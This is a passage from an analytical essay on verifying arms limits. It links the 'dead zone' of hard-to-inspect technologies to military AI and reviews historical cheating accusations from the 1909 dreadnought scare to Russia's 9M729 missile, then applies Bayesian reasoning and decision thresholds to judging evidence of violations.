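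They call the last group the "dead zone", and a technology can move into it, as satellites did. Early satellites did few jobs, and American analysts were confident that they could recognise one carrying a bomb. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and shipping companies were coming to depend on satellites. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times in the following years to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet diplomats wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections needed to try would reveal too much.

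Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well. Its military purpose may be visible only in the software, and it will be built into so many other systems that governments will refuse to show it. The three systems used earlier to test the Shenzhen wording are practical examples, though they don't all fit equally well.

An air-defence battery is easy to recognise as a weapon, but outside observers can't see the software setting that determines whether a soldier approves each shot. A drone swarm is harder to classify, since a factory can make similar aircraft for farmers and soldiers and add the attack software later. Targeting software is the hardest to classify, because the methods that pick out a missile launcher in an image can also pick out a lorry for a logistics company.

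The software in all three scores high on the scale of use, because armies can use similar programs for planning, supply and intelligence. Inspecting targeting software probably carries the greatest risk, because an inspector who saw how it chose its targets could learn which satellites, intercepts and informants had supplied the data. Even an inspector checking only whether an officer had time to think would have to come very close to seeing those secrets.

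The dead zone does not settle whether states can agree to limit military AI, for two reasons. First, Vaynman and Volpe left out of their data any technology that serves only as a component of weapons or improves their performance, as much military AI does. Their view of AI is therefore a forecast from similar technologies, not a finding. Second, states have made agreements about technologies inside the zone. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons based on a technology that scores badly on both scales, though it has serious verification problems. Such technologies seem to prevent verification more reliably than they prevent promises, and the Lima and Shenzhen statements make promises without providing for verification.

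Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of which AI they own. A rule against attacking early-warning satellites, for example, would not require anyone to inspect the attacker's software. However, other states would learn of a violation only after the damage was done. The Shenzhen understanding also limits conduct, but it is a poor example of the idea because the damage from a strike may not show whether an officer approved it.

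### Keeping quiet about cheating

A government that catches a rival cheating may keep silent to protect a spy or a satellite. It may also fear that exposing the violation would weaken the rules. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue that exposure often has this effect, contrary to the common assumption that it strengthens rules by shaming violators. Other states learn that violations are more common than they had thought and become more afraid of the violator. Governments that understand this publicise only some of what they find. The evidence comes mainly from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. When Carnegie and Carson presented the idea earlier, they compared it with studies in which publicity about crime and drug use encouraged more of both.

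Exposing one state's violation of an arms limit could lead others to abandon the limit too. Suppose ten states have accepted a limit on autonomous weapons and one is secretly breaking it. A second state would abandon the limit if it learned of one violator, a third if it learned of two, and so on. The other nine states keep the limit while the violation stays secret, but if someone publishes it, each departure triggers the next until no state keeps the limit.

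Real states are unlikely to follow such a neat pattern, and the example leaves out punishment. If the other nine see exposure lead to sanctions, they may comply out of fear. When only two states have agreed to a limit, fewer others can copy a violator, but a neighbour could still be alarmed. If Washington published proof that China had secretly built swarms that attack without human approval, Japan might start building its own, even though it was never party to the deal.

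Silence also makes it hard for others to tell whether a government has found no violation by a rival, or has found one and decided that publicity would do more harm. The United States has published no finding on military AI, which is consistent with either explanation.

Governments face a similar choice about whether to reveal their own weapons. A secret weapon works better in war but can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but keeps it secret until it is too late to deter an attack. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) opens with the film to introduce the problem of secret capabilities and deterrence.

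In their later article *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could be duplicated and if they doubt that the rival could counter it. By that reasoning, a navy might reveal the size of a drone swarm, which a rival can do little about, but hide how the drones divide up their targets, which a rival could exploit with decoys. Cyber weapons are the hardest to reveal, because once the owner of a network knows about the flaw a weapon exploits, the owner can repair it and the weapon no longer works.

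Government disclosures are not always informative. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes how a state can reveal just enough about a capability to make its competitors spend money defending against something they only partly understand. A parade of drones could be a warning, a bluff or an attempt to make a rival waste money, and officials in the rival state who want a larger programme of their own have little reason to choose the least alarming interpretation.

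### Advice for a secret swarm programme

Suppose the American president has a classified programme to build an autonomous drone swarm, and Chinese officials suspect it exists. Armstrong and colleagues' model would support keeping its progress secret if the two countries are hostile and nearly level, because Chinese engineers who learned that they were a few months behind would have the strongest reason to skip tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model supports secrecy only if a small lead would decide the contest. That seems unlikely for drones, which an enemy can jam, shoot down or copy. If Chinese officials also overestimate the swarm, as American officials once overestimated Soviet missiles, the president should consider telling them roughly how good it is. A cyber weapon that could disable a command network on the first day of a war would provide something closer to a decisive lead, so both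 models would support secrecy in that case.

The leading country could also trade other knowledge for restraint. In the model behind *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one risky technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain resembles the one that gave countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. US policymakers would be hard to persuade, since their government restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

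Baliga and Sjöström's model is relevant to how American officials treat weaker states. Demanding that a small country open its drone programme to inspection could push it to build the drones, unless the United States could convince that country that an honest answer would not provoke an attack. The model is of little use to the president, because everyone knows that the United States is armed.

If the president wanted a limit on swarms, American officials would, under Coe and Vaynman's model, need to work out what Chinese inspectors could learn beyond whether the United States was complying. Offering to open everything to inspection would be a mistake, and so would signing a limit that nobody could check well enough to deter cheating. Vaynman and Volpe would look for a rule about how swarms are used. For instance, the two governments could agree not to send swarms near each other's nuclear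 forces, and each could check compliance by watching its own bases.

The advice on handling violations is the hardest to follow. If American intelligence found that China had broken such a rule, the president would have a reason, under Carnegie and Carson's argument, to raise it privately with Beijing first. But Congress, allies and the public would have no evidence to examine. If the president later asked for money for a larger secret programme because of a violation that officials would not describe, outsiders could not tell whether officials were protecting a real discovery, had made a mistake or had invented the violation.

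## Were past accusations of cheating true?

When a government accuses a rival on secret evidence, outsiders usually wait years to learn whether the accusation was true. Archives, defectors and sometimes the weapons themselves have since provided much of the answer for five older disputes, which concerned battleships, toxins, germs, a radar and a missile. None involved AI, and in the battleship dispute the accused country had not agreed to any limit.

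### Germany's battleships, 1909

Germany's Fleet Laws set out how many large warships its navy would order each year. British planners relied on this published timetable, although no agreement bound Germany to it. They expected Germany to have at most 13 dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship and battle cruiser, by the spring of 1912, compared with Britain's 18.

On 16 March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told the House of Commons that German yards had started ships early and that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by 1912. The Spectator (1909) reported that Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, thought Germany could have 21 by July 1912, and possibly 25.

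McKenna had good evidence that work had begun early. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces it through the Admiralty's files. In October 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin confirmed that the German navy had already placed two battleship orders that were not due until the following April. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers, was refused entry to the Schichau yard in Danzig, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw the keel of a large battleship, weeks before the contract was due. He also reported that the arms maker Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for half a year's work, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year.

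Dawson's firm, Vickers, would profit from a bigger British fleet. The Admiralty had demanded an "unprejudiced source" when another arms manufacturer reported Krupp's expansion, but it trusted Dawson, probably because of his years in the navy.

Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. For 1909 the government asked for four, with the power to order four more if Germany's shipbuilding required it. Crowds demanded all eight. McKenna confirmed the extra four in July.

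| Forecast or count | German dreadnoughts |
|---|---|
| Expected from the published timetable, spring 1912 | 13 |
| Admiralty's forecast, spring 1912 | 17 |
| Admiralty's worst case, spring 1912 | 21 |
| Balfour's highest figure, July 1912 | 25 |
| Actual number, spring 1912 | 10 |

The German naval minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, admitted at the end of March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early. He said he did it to get a better price and expected the yards to deliver on the normal date. The yards did not deliver early. They needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, partly because the firms that made the armour had a monopoly and were usually late. In February 1911 McKenna told Parliament that the reasons for the early contracts had been money and jobs, and that the large first payments, which he had taken as a sign of faster building, were for more expensive ships (Hansard, 1911).

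In August 1908, before McKenna made the accusation, the head of the navy, Admiral John Fisher, had given him an innocent explanation: the Germans might lay down an extra dreadnought because their dockyards were short of work. By the following spring the Admiralty had caught Tirpitz doing something he had always denied, and it no longer believed him about anything else. Seligmann thinks this distrust was prudent, and he makes a good case that the officials were sincere. But they had direct evidence only that ships had been started early. They inferred that the ships would also be finished early, which was the part that mattered for 1912.

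### Yellow rain, 1981

Two treaties covered the next accusation. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons and toxins.

In West Berlin on 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of breaking both. He said that it had supplied poisons made from moulds to its allies in Laos and Vietnam, who had used them against resistance fighters and villagers, and that the same poisons had been used in Afghanistan. American officials counted 260 attacks in Laos by the end of that year, with at least 6,500 deaths. Bowman (1983) explained to Congress that whether anyone had used such weapons and whether the Soviet Union was involved were separate questions.

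Most of the evidence came from Hmong refugees, members of a highland people whom the CIA had armed during the Vietnam War. They described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people vomit blood. Some brought leaves with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota found three trichothecenes, which are toxins made by mould, on one set of leaves and stems from Cambodia, and reported more in later samples. Officials also said they had compelling intelligence but would not release it.

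On 8 February 1982, less than five months after Haig's speech, President Ronald Reagan certified to Congress that new nerve gas weapons were essential to the national interest. The United States had made none since 1969. The new weapons were "binary", meaning they keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until firing. NZPA-Reuter reported that Reagan wanted $705 million for chemical warfare in the next budget, up from $532 million. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (1982), senators opposed to the plan put the first purchases of binary weapons at more than $30 million.

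The physical evidence began to weaken almost immediately. In January 1982 a British government scientist examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials answered that the Soviets had added pollen to carry the toxin into the lungs, and one of them called it a "clever mixture". But the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, no two spots held the same blend, and the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, went to Thailand in March 1984 with two bee experts. Near Chiang Mai they saw wild honeybees leave their nests, fly almost out of sight and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre in a few minutes. Refugees shown bee droppings on leaves identified them as the poison.

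The toxin results were also doubtful. The Minnesota laboratory had found its highest concentration, 143 parts per million, in a sample from Laos, but the US Army's and British laboratories found no toxin in their portions of it. The Army tested 251 samples from alleged attack sites, and none were positive. According to a 1987 American military intelligence report, 24 of the 146 people whom the Minnesota laboratory had tested only for comparison were also positive. A positive test therefore could not show that someone had been attacked, whether those people had eaten mouldy food or the laboratory had made errors.

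Starting in late 1983, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments interviewed the refugees again. One man who had reported seeing six people die now said that others had told him about the deaths. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks had supposedly happened, but had never seen one. In November 1985 the team cabled Washington that the information was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government did not publish this. Meselson and Robinson obtained the cables through the Freedom of Information Act.

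Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, describes serious arguments for the charge. Bees had flown over the region for centuries, yet the reports came only from places where Soviet allies were fighting rebels, and officials said the reports matched known military operations. Three of the analysts behind the original finding still stood by it. They argued that the toxins had decayed before the later tests, and a US Navy researcher did find that trichothecenes disappear from leaf surfaces in under a week.

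The decay argument is a problem for the accusers too, because the Minnesota laboratory received its strongest sample seven months after the alleged attack. The war zones were where American officials were asking about poison. In 1976 villagers in Jiangsu, China, where there was no war, also mistook showers of bee droppings for poison and called them "yellow rain".

Tucker treats the question as open, and the United States had not withdrawn its charge about Laos and Cambodia when he wrote. However, Robert Gates conceded at his 1991 confirmation hearing to lead the CIA that the allegation about Afghanistan was false. Meselson and Robinson make the stronger case on toxins, since the samples were bee droppings and nobody could reproduce the chemical findings. Other chemical weapons may have been used in Laos. Tear gas probably was, and Tucker raises the possibility of some unidentified agent.

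### Soviet germ weapons and Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention has had no formal system for checking compliance since it took effect in 1975. Tucker and Zilinskas write in *Assessing U.S. Proposals to Strengthen the Biological Weapons* that repeated efforts to fix this weakness have failed. The convention's drafters had few options because, according to Chayes (2021), remote sensing could not detect biological weapons and East and West could not agree on inspections.

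Each superpower suspected the other of cheating. President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials thought he was lying. Ken Alibek, later deputy director of Biopreparat, the civilian front for much of the Soviet programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had hidden their work better. They had some grounds for doubt. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had also used double agents to feed Moscow false stories of a secret American germ programme. If he is right, American officials helped to persuade the Soviet Union that such a programme existed.

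Anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April and May 1979. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory there and made its accusation in March 1980. It had émigrés' stories and intelligence on the site, known as Compound 19. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, which can cause anthrax. When doctors from Moscow presented this explanation in the United States in 1988, Meselson, who had been right about the bees, found it plausible.

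American officials cited Sverdlovsk and yellow rain as proof that Moscow cheated on treaties. They spent more on biological defence in the 1980s but did not resume making biological weapons. By then the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and their superiors justified the work by pointing to an American programme that they believed existed.

People inside the country provided most of the confirmation. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments raised this with Mikhail Gorbachev before the public heard of it. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who was Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told a newspaper that military work had caused it. Russia has never published a full account of the programme.

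Yeltsin's admission did not explain how the outbreak had happened. Meselson, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin and their colleagues worked that out in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so they interviewed families, read gravestones and mapped where each victim had been in the daytime. Most had been in a narrow strip running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther along that line, sheep and cattle had died in villages up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along the line on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Contaminated meat sold around the city would not have produced this pattern. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden from the authorities also showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. At least 66 people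 died, and the escaped spores may have weighed less than a gram.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. One article allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A large radar deep inland could help guide interceptors across the whole country. Such radars take years to build, so the ban gave each side years of warning if the other began preparing a nationwide defence.

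In the summer of 1983 American satellites photographed a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's periphery, facing outward. This one stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration told Congress in January 1984 that it was "almost certainly" a violation, and dropped the qualification a year later. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and accused the United States of violations over its own radars in Greenland and Britain.

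Evidence about the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk came mostly from national technical means, the satellites, sensors and other remote monitoring that a state uses without the other side's help. The building looked like Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere, and it was poorly angled for tracking satellites. In September 1987 Soviet officials let three members of the US Congress walk through it with cameras. The visitors found that it was shoddily built and years from completion.

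Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, cited the radar as a sign that Moscow was preparing a nationwide defence of its own.

On 23 October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his country's legislature that the radar was an open violation of the treaty, and complained that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth about it. According to Soviet accounts published later, the armed forces had a gap in their early-warning coverage, and building near Krasnoyarsk was cheaper than building on the permafrost farther north, where the treaty would have allowed it. The Americans were therefore right that the radar violated the treaty, but the more frightening explanation of its purpose was probably wrong.

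### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, so each side then had to rely on its own intelligence.

In July 2014 the US State Department announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. American diplomats had raised the matter privately the year before, but no official publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017.

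Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public explanation in November 2018. The treaty let a country test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flown it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test might have been legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Coats released no flight data, but NATO governments saw more of the evidence in private and backed the finding. The Dutch government said that its own intelligence services had confirmed it.

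Russian officials gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. In January 2019 they displayed its launcher and canister outside Moscow for foreign military attachés, but the United States and its main allies did not attend. The display could not have done much to settle the dispute over range, because observers cannot determine a missile's range by looking at its canister.

Congress had authorised research on an American missile of the same class in late 2017. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, and 16 days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile off the coast of California, which flew more than 500 kilometres. The test used a Mark 41 launcher. Russia had long complained that American launchers of the same family in Romania could fire cruise missiles, which would break the treaty. The Pentagon said that the launchers in Romania were set up differently and could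 not do so.

Russia has never admitted the violation, but in October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country, and a military source told the agency that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Photographs of wreckage showed parts marked with the missile's designation. This evidence doesn't quite prove what Russia tested before 2014, because engineers could have extended the missile's range after 2019, but it makes Russia's stated range of 480 kilometres very hard to believe.

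### Right about the facts, wrong about their meaning

| Accusation | Was it true? | Time to resolution | What resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German battleships, 1909 | Early start true, early completion false | About 2 years | German delivery dates and McKenna's correction |
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Toxin claim almost certainly false; formally unresolved | About 3 years for the yellow spots | Microscopes, a field trip and repeated laboratory tests |
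| Sverdlovsk, 1980 | True | 12 years to the admission, 14 to the study | Defectors, a change of government, and a map of the victims |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1984 | True, though probably not for the purpose alleged | Nearly 6 years | Satellite images and a Soviet admission |
| 9M729 missile, 2014 | Very probably true; Russia denies it | About 11 years to strong public evidence | Reported use in war |

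These cases can't show how often accusations of cheating are false. They are famous because people disputed them and someone later opened the files. An accusation that a government quietly dropped, or a violation that nobody noticed, would not be on the list. The accusers' record would look worse if the list included the missile gap, and better if it included a few violations that the guilty state soon admitted.

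The accusers had often seen something real. Dawson saw a keel, the refugees' leaves had yellow spots, and the satellites photographed a radar. The mistakes came when officials decided what the keel or the spots meant. It is therefore worth judging an observation separately from the conclusion others drew from it, because the two can deserve very different amounts of trust.

Being right about one accusation also did not make someone reliable on the next. A reader who trusted Meselson over the US government would have been right about Laos and, until the early 1990s, wrong about Sverdlovsk. Meselson corrected himself by collecting evidence in Sverdlovsk.

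### Did the accusations cause the build-ups?

The battleship scare comes closest to having caused an arms race. McKenna took office wanting to cut spending, but the reports from Germany changed his mind. Prime Minister Herbert Asquith told the Commons that the government wanted the power to order four extra ships only because Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts instead of 13.

McKenna withdrew the forecast on 29 March 1909, 13 days after making it, but confirmed the ships anyway four months later. By then he had added other reasons. Hansard's *Shipbuilding naval policy* records him citing four new battleships each for Italy and Austria, and the 11 large ships that Germany had laid down in three years while Britain laid down eight. In 1911 the MP Robert Harcourt asked him what had justified the extra ships once the forecast was withdrawn. McKenna replied that the answer was too long for a parliamentary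 question, according to Hansard (1911). His new reasons had some merit, and Britain was at war with Germany five years after the scare. But the accusation had already won support for the programme, which could then continue without it.

The nerve gas programme was older than the accusation of toxin warfare. The Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War* notes that the US Army had asked for money to build a binary weapons plant in 1975. The yellow rain allegations also did not persuade Congress. In May 1984 the House of Representatives refused the money for the third year running, by 247 votes to 179, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Push On by Pentagon to Win Nerve Gas Approval*. Congress gave conditional approval in 1985. That June Reagan (1985), in *Message to the Congress*, had cited a commission which found that the existing American stockpile could not deter a chemical attack.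 That argument did not depend on the allegations about Laos. Final assembly of the shells had to wait for another presidential certification, in October 1987. Some critics accused the administration of inventing yellow rain to sell the weapons, but the record fits better with officials believing a bad accusation and finding it useful.

Reagan announced his missile shield in March 1983, some months before satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar, so the radar can only have helped him defend a plan he already had.

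Soviet officers had been working on biological weapons for decades before the United States promised to give up its own, but their belief that the Americans were cheating helped keep the programme going after 1972. That belief also became useful to them. In December 1991 Alibek toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. By his account, military officials still wanted the delegation to report finding an American programme.

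The American missile research of 2017 came three years after the accusation against Russia. But President Donald Trump also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build the same weapons. The US Army first sent a launcher for such missiles abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines, which is within range of China and far from European Russia. The Russian violation gave the United States a legal and diplomatic reason to leave the treaty, but it doesn't by itself explain what the country wanted to build afterwards.

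### What carries over to military AI

The British mistake of 1909 would be easy to repeat. The Admiralty's staff understood the difference between capacity and intention, but they disregarded it after catching Tirpitz in one false denial. An analyst might see a Chinese factory double its drone output and learn that engineers there are training software to pick targets. Both reports could be accurate, and the army could still intend to have an officer approve each attack.

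The 9M729 dispute also has a close parallel in military AI. Suppose an army tests a drone under an operator's control in one exercise and tests the same targeting software without an operator in a simulation. Neither test would necessarily break a rule about major military actions, but together they would show that the army could fight without human involvement. Unlike the missile treaty, the Shenzhen understanding limits only conduct, so having that ability would not break it.

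The Krasnoyarsk dispute was easier to settle because the treaty restricted things that could be seen, namely where a radar could stand and which way it could face. American officials didn't have to prove what the Soviet armed forces meant to do with the radar. No agreed restriction on military AI yet applies to something so visible.

Rivals in military AI also will not have the same physical evidence to argue over. Researchers could still map the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths along the path of the wind more than a decade later, but an operator can set a drone's software to fire without approval and set it back before anyone looks. Even where evidence survives, waiting six or twelve years would be far too long, because the disputed software would be obsolete and both sides would have built several generations of replacements.

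Insiders would matter at least as much in military AI as they did in the Soviet case. Pasechnik knew what his institute was for, and the two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had kept the tissue. A programmer or drone operator could know just as surely whether a person had approved a strike, but a government that learned this from one defector would still need a second source.

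## How strong must the evidence of a violation be?

A second source strengthens the evidence of a violation but rarely proves it. A defector may be lying, and a satellite photograph may have an innocent explanation. Officials must decide how much to believe the evidence and how sure to be before acting on it. Simple mathematics helps with both decisions. The best examples come from disputes over nuclear testing, because there has not yet been a comparable dispute over AI.

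### What one piece of evidence is worth

Suppose two states have banned a type of missile, and one sees trucks arriving at night at the other's test range. Its analysts estimate that such traffic appears in 80 per cent of violations and in 10 per cent of innocent cases, because the other state also tests legal rockets there. The traffic is therefore eight times as likely if there was a violation as if there was none, which means its likelihood ratio is 8.

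Bayes' rule, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines the likelihood ratio with the analyst's prior, meaning the probability of a violation before the evidence arrived. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A trusting analyst starts at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 9, or 47 per cent. Of 1,000 such cases, 100 are violations, and 80 of those have night traffic. The other 900 are innocent, and 90 of those have it too. So 80 of the 170 cases with night traffic are violations, which is also 47 per cent.

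A suspicious analyst starts at odds of 1 to 1 (50 per cent) and ends at 8 to 1 (89 per cent). Both analysts are honest and have calculated correctly. They draw different conclusions from the same photograph because they already held different views of the rival.

More evidence brings the two analysts' estimates closer together if it is independent. A second sign with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise the trusting analyst's estimate to 88 per cent and the suspicious analyst's to 98. But the second sign adds very little if both come from the same informant, or if one witness is repeating another's story, as happened with yellow rain.

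Missing evidence can also lower suspicion, but only if a real violation would probably have left something to find. If there is no night traffic, the likelihood ratio is 20 per cent divided by 90 per cent, or about 0.22, and the suspicious analyst's estimate drops from 50 to 18 per cent. But a violator who knows about the satellites may send the trucks by day. If 85 per cent of violators do that, the ratio is 0.94 and the estimate only drops to 49 per cent.

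Nobody has records of a thousand violations, so these percentages are guesses. Analysts are most likely to misjudge the percentage for innocent cases, because they spend their time looking for violations. If night traffic actually appears in 40 per cent of innocent cases, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and the trusting analyst should put the probability of a violation at only 18 per cent.

### How sure is sure enough?

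Let p be the probability of a violation given all the evidence, C the harm from responding to an innocent rival, and L the harm from doing nothing about a real violation. The expected harm is (1 − p)C if the government responds and pL if it does nothing. The government should therefore respond if pL > (1 − p)C, which simplifies to p > C/(C + L).

In the table, ignoring a real violation costs 20 in every row, and only the response changes.

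| Response | Cost if the rival is innocent (C) | Respond if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the rival in private | 1 | 5% |
| Accuse it in public | 10 | 33% |
| Leave the agreement | 80 | 80% |

A government needs little evidence to ask a rival privately about a suspected violation, because an innocent rival can answer. It needs much more to leave the agreement, because a mistaken government would needlessly remove the limits on both sides. After seeing the night traffic, both analysts would support a public accusation, but only the suspicious one would support leaving. The trusting analyst would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 36 to support leaving, while the suspicious one needs only 4.

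The formula generously assumes that the response undoes all the harm from a real violation. If leaving the agreement would recover only a quarter of the loss, the 20 becomes 5, the threshold rises to 94 per cent, and even the suspicious analyst would stay. The formula also omits the risk that a private question will warn a guilty rival to hide its work better.

The threshold falls as L rises. If the suspected violation is a cyber weapon that could disable a country's command network, officials might put L at 320, and the threshold for leaving drops to 20 per cent. The lower threshold may be quite right, but this also means an official can lower the standard of proof without new evidence by describing the violation as more dangerous.

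Fred Iklé, an American strategist, asked in a 1961 article what would happen after a violation was detected. He thought that a government planning to cheat would worry less about getting caught than about how its opponents would respond. Those opponents might argue over the evidence or refuse to pay for rearmament. On this view, even perfect monitoring does not deter cheating if the response is weak. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, quoted Iklé to diplomats in Geneva in February 2026 to defend Trump's withdrawal from two treaties that Russia had violated. The Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) reproduces his speech. Iklé's question also applies to the accuser, since a government that leaves a treaty has to show that it is safer outside.

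### How governments grade their findings

Under a published directive, revised in 2015, American intelligence analysts use "likely" or "probable" to mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" to mean 80 to 95, and "almost certain" to mean 95 to 99. They separately state high, moderate or low confidence, depending on the quality of their sources and reasoning. An analyst with one untested informant might judge a violation likely with low confidence, meaning that the next report could easily change the estimate. Analysts must not put the two in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Even when analysts have high confidence that a violation is "likely", they are estimating at least a one in five chance that there was none.

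The State Department's compliance reports also use graded language, but without attaching numbers to it. Officials may find a violation, call one probable or likely, decline to certify that a state is complying, or record "concerns". Some of these grades describe the facts and others describe the law. In August 2019 the department wrote that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but it did not conclude that China had broken the test ban (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). If "probably" meant what it does in intelligence assessments, then under the table above the finding would justify publicly accusing China but not leaving an agreement.

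Private forums let governments act on weaker evidence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about their new missile agreements. The delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. In 1973 American officials asked about new Soviet silos that could have held forbidden missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were launch-control posts, and American analysts later agreed. The Soviets complained that large shelters over American missile silos blocked the view from space. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather during construction, and eventually made them smaller.

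Either complaint could have become a public scandal. The commission had less success with the radar near Krasnoyarsk. A private forum can't make a guilty state tell the truth, although it does give an innocent one a chance to explain itself.

Some breaches are unintentional. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states usually break treaties because the wording is ambiguous or because they lack the money, skill or time to comply, and seldom because they have calculated that they would gain by cheating. They therefore preferred explanation and help to punishment. In 1976, for example, Soviet officials told the commission that they had missed a deadline for dismantling old missile launchers, and they finished the job within months.

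George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in 1996 that compliance may look good mainly because states sign treaties that require little of them. A treaty that required real sacrifice would tempt states to cheat and would need enforcement. The Soviet germ weapons programme supports their argument, since a state couldn't build such a programme by misunderstanding a treaty. But Chayes and Chayes are right that an analyst should consider accident and confusion as well as cheating. Otherwise, the analyst will mistake evidence that fits an accident for evidence of deliberate cheating.

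### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned American and Soviet underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The two governments agreed to respect the limit from 1976, though neither had ratified the treaty. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". In Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of expert posts, Michael Krepon describes the treaty in those years as stuck in "Senate limbo" amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

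American analysts could not measure a Soviet bomb directly. They worked from the magnitude of the seismic waves it produced, using an equation of this form:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The values of a and b depend on the rock. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where a is about 3.92 and b about 0.81. Later research put a at about 4.45 and b at about 0.75 for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in what is now Kazakhstan.

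The difference arises because Nevada sits above hot, partly molten rock deep underground that absorbs much of the energy of short seismic waves. The rock under eastern Kazakhstan is older and colder, so the waves lose less energy before they reach distant instruments. By these formulas, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at the Soviet site. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would calculate a yield of about 465 kilotons, three times the limit.

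American officials knew about this effect and corrected for it, but seismologists disagreed about how large the correction should be. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University was among those who thought it was too small. He and his colleagues used surface waves, which the hot rock weakens less, and found that the largest Soviet tests were close to the limit. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, and American newspapers reported that the change lowered the agency's estimates by about a fifth.

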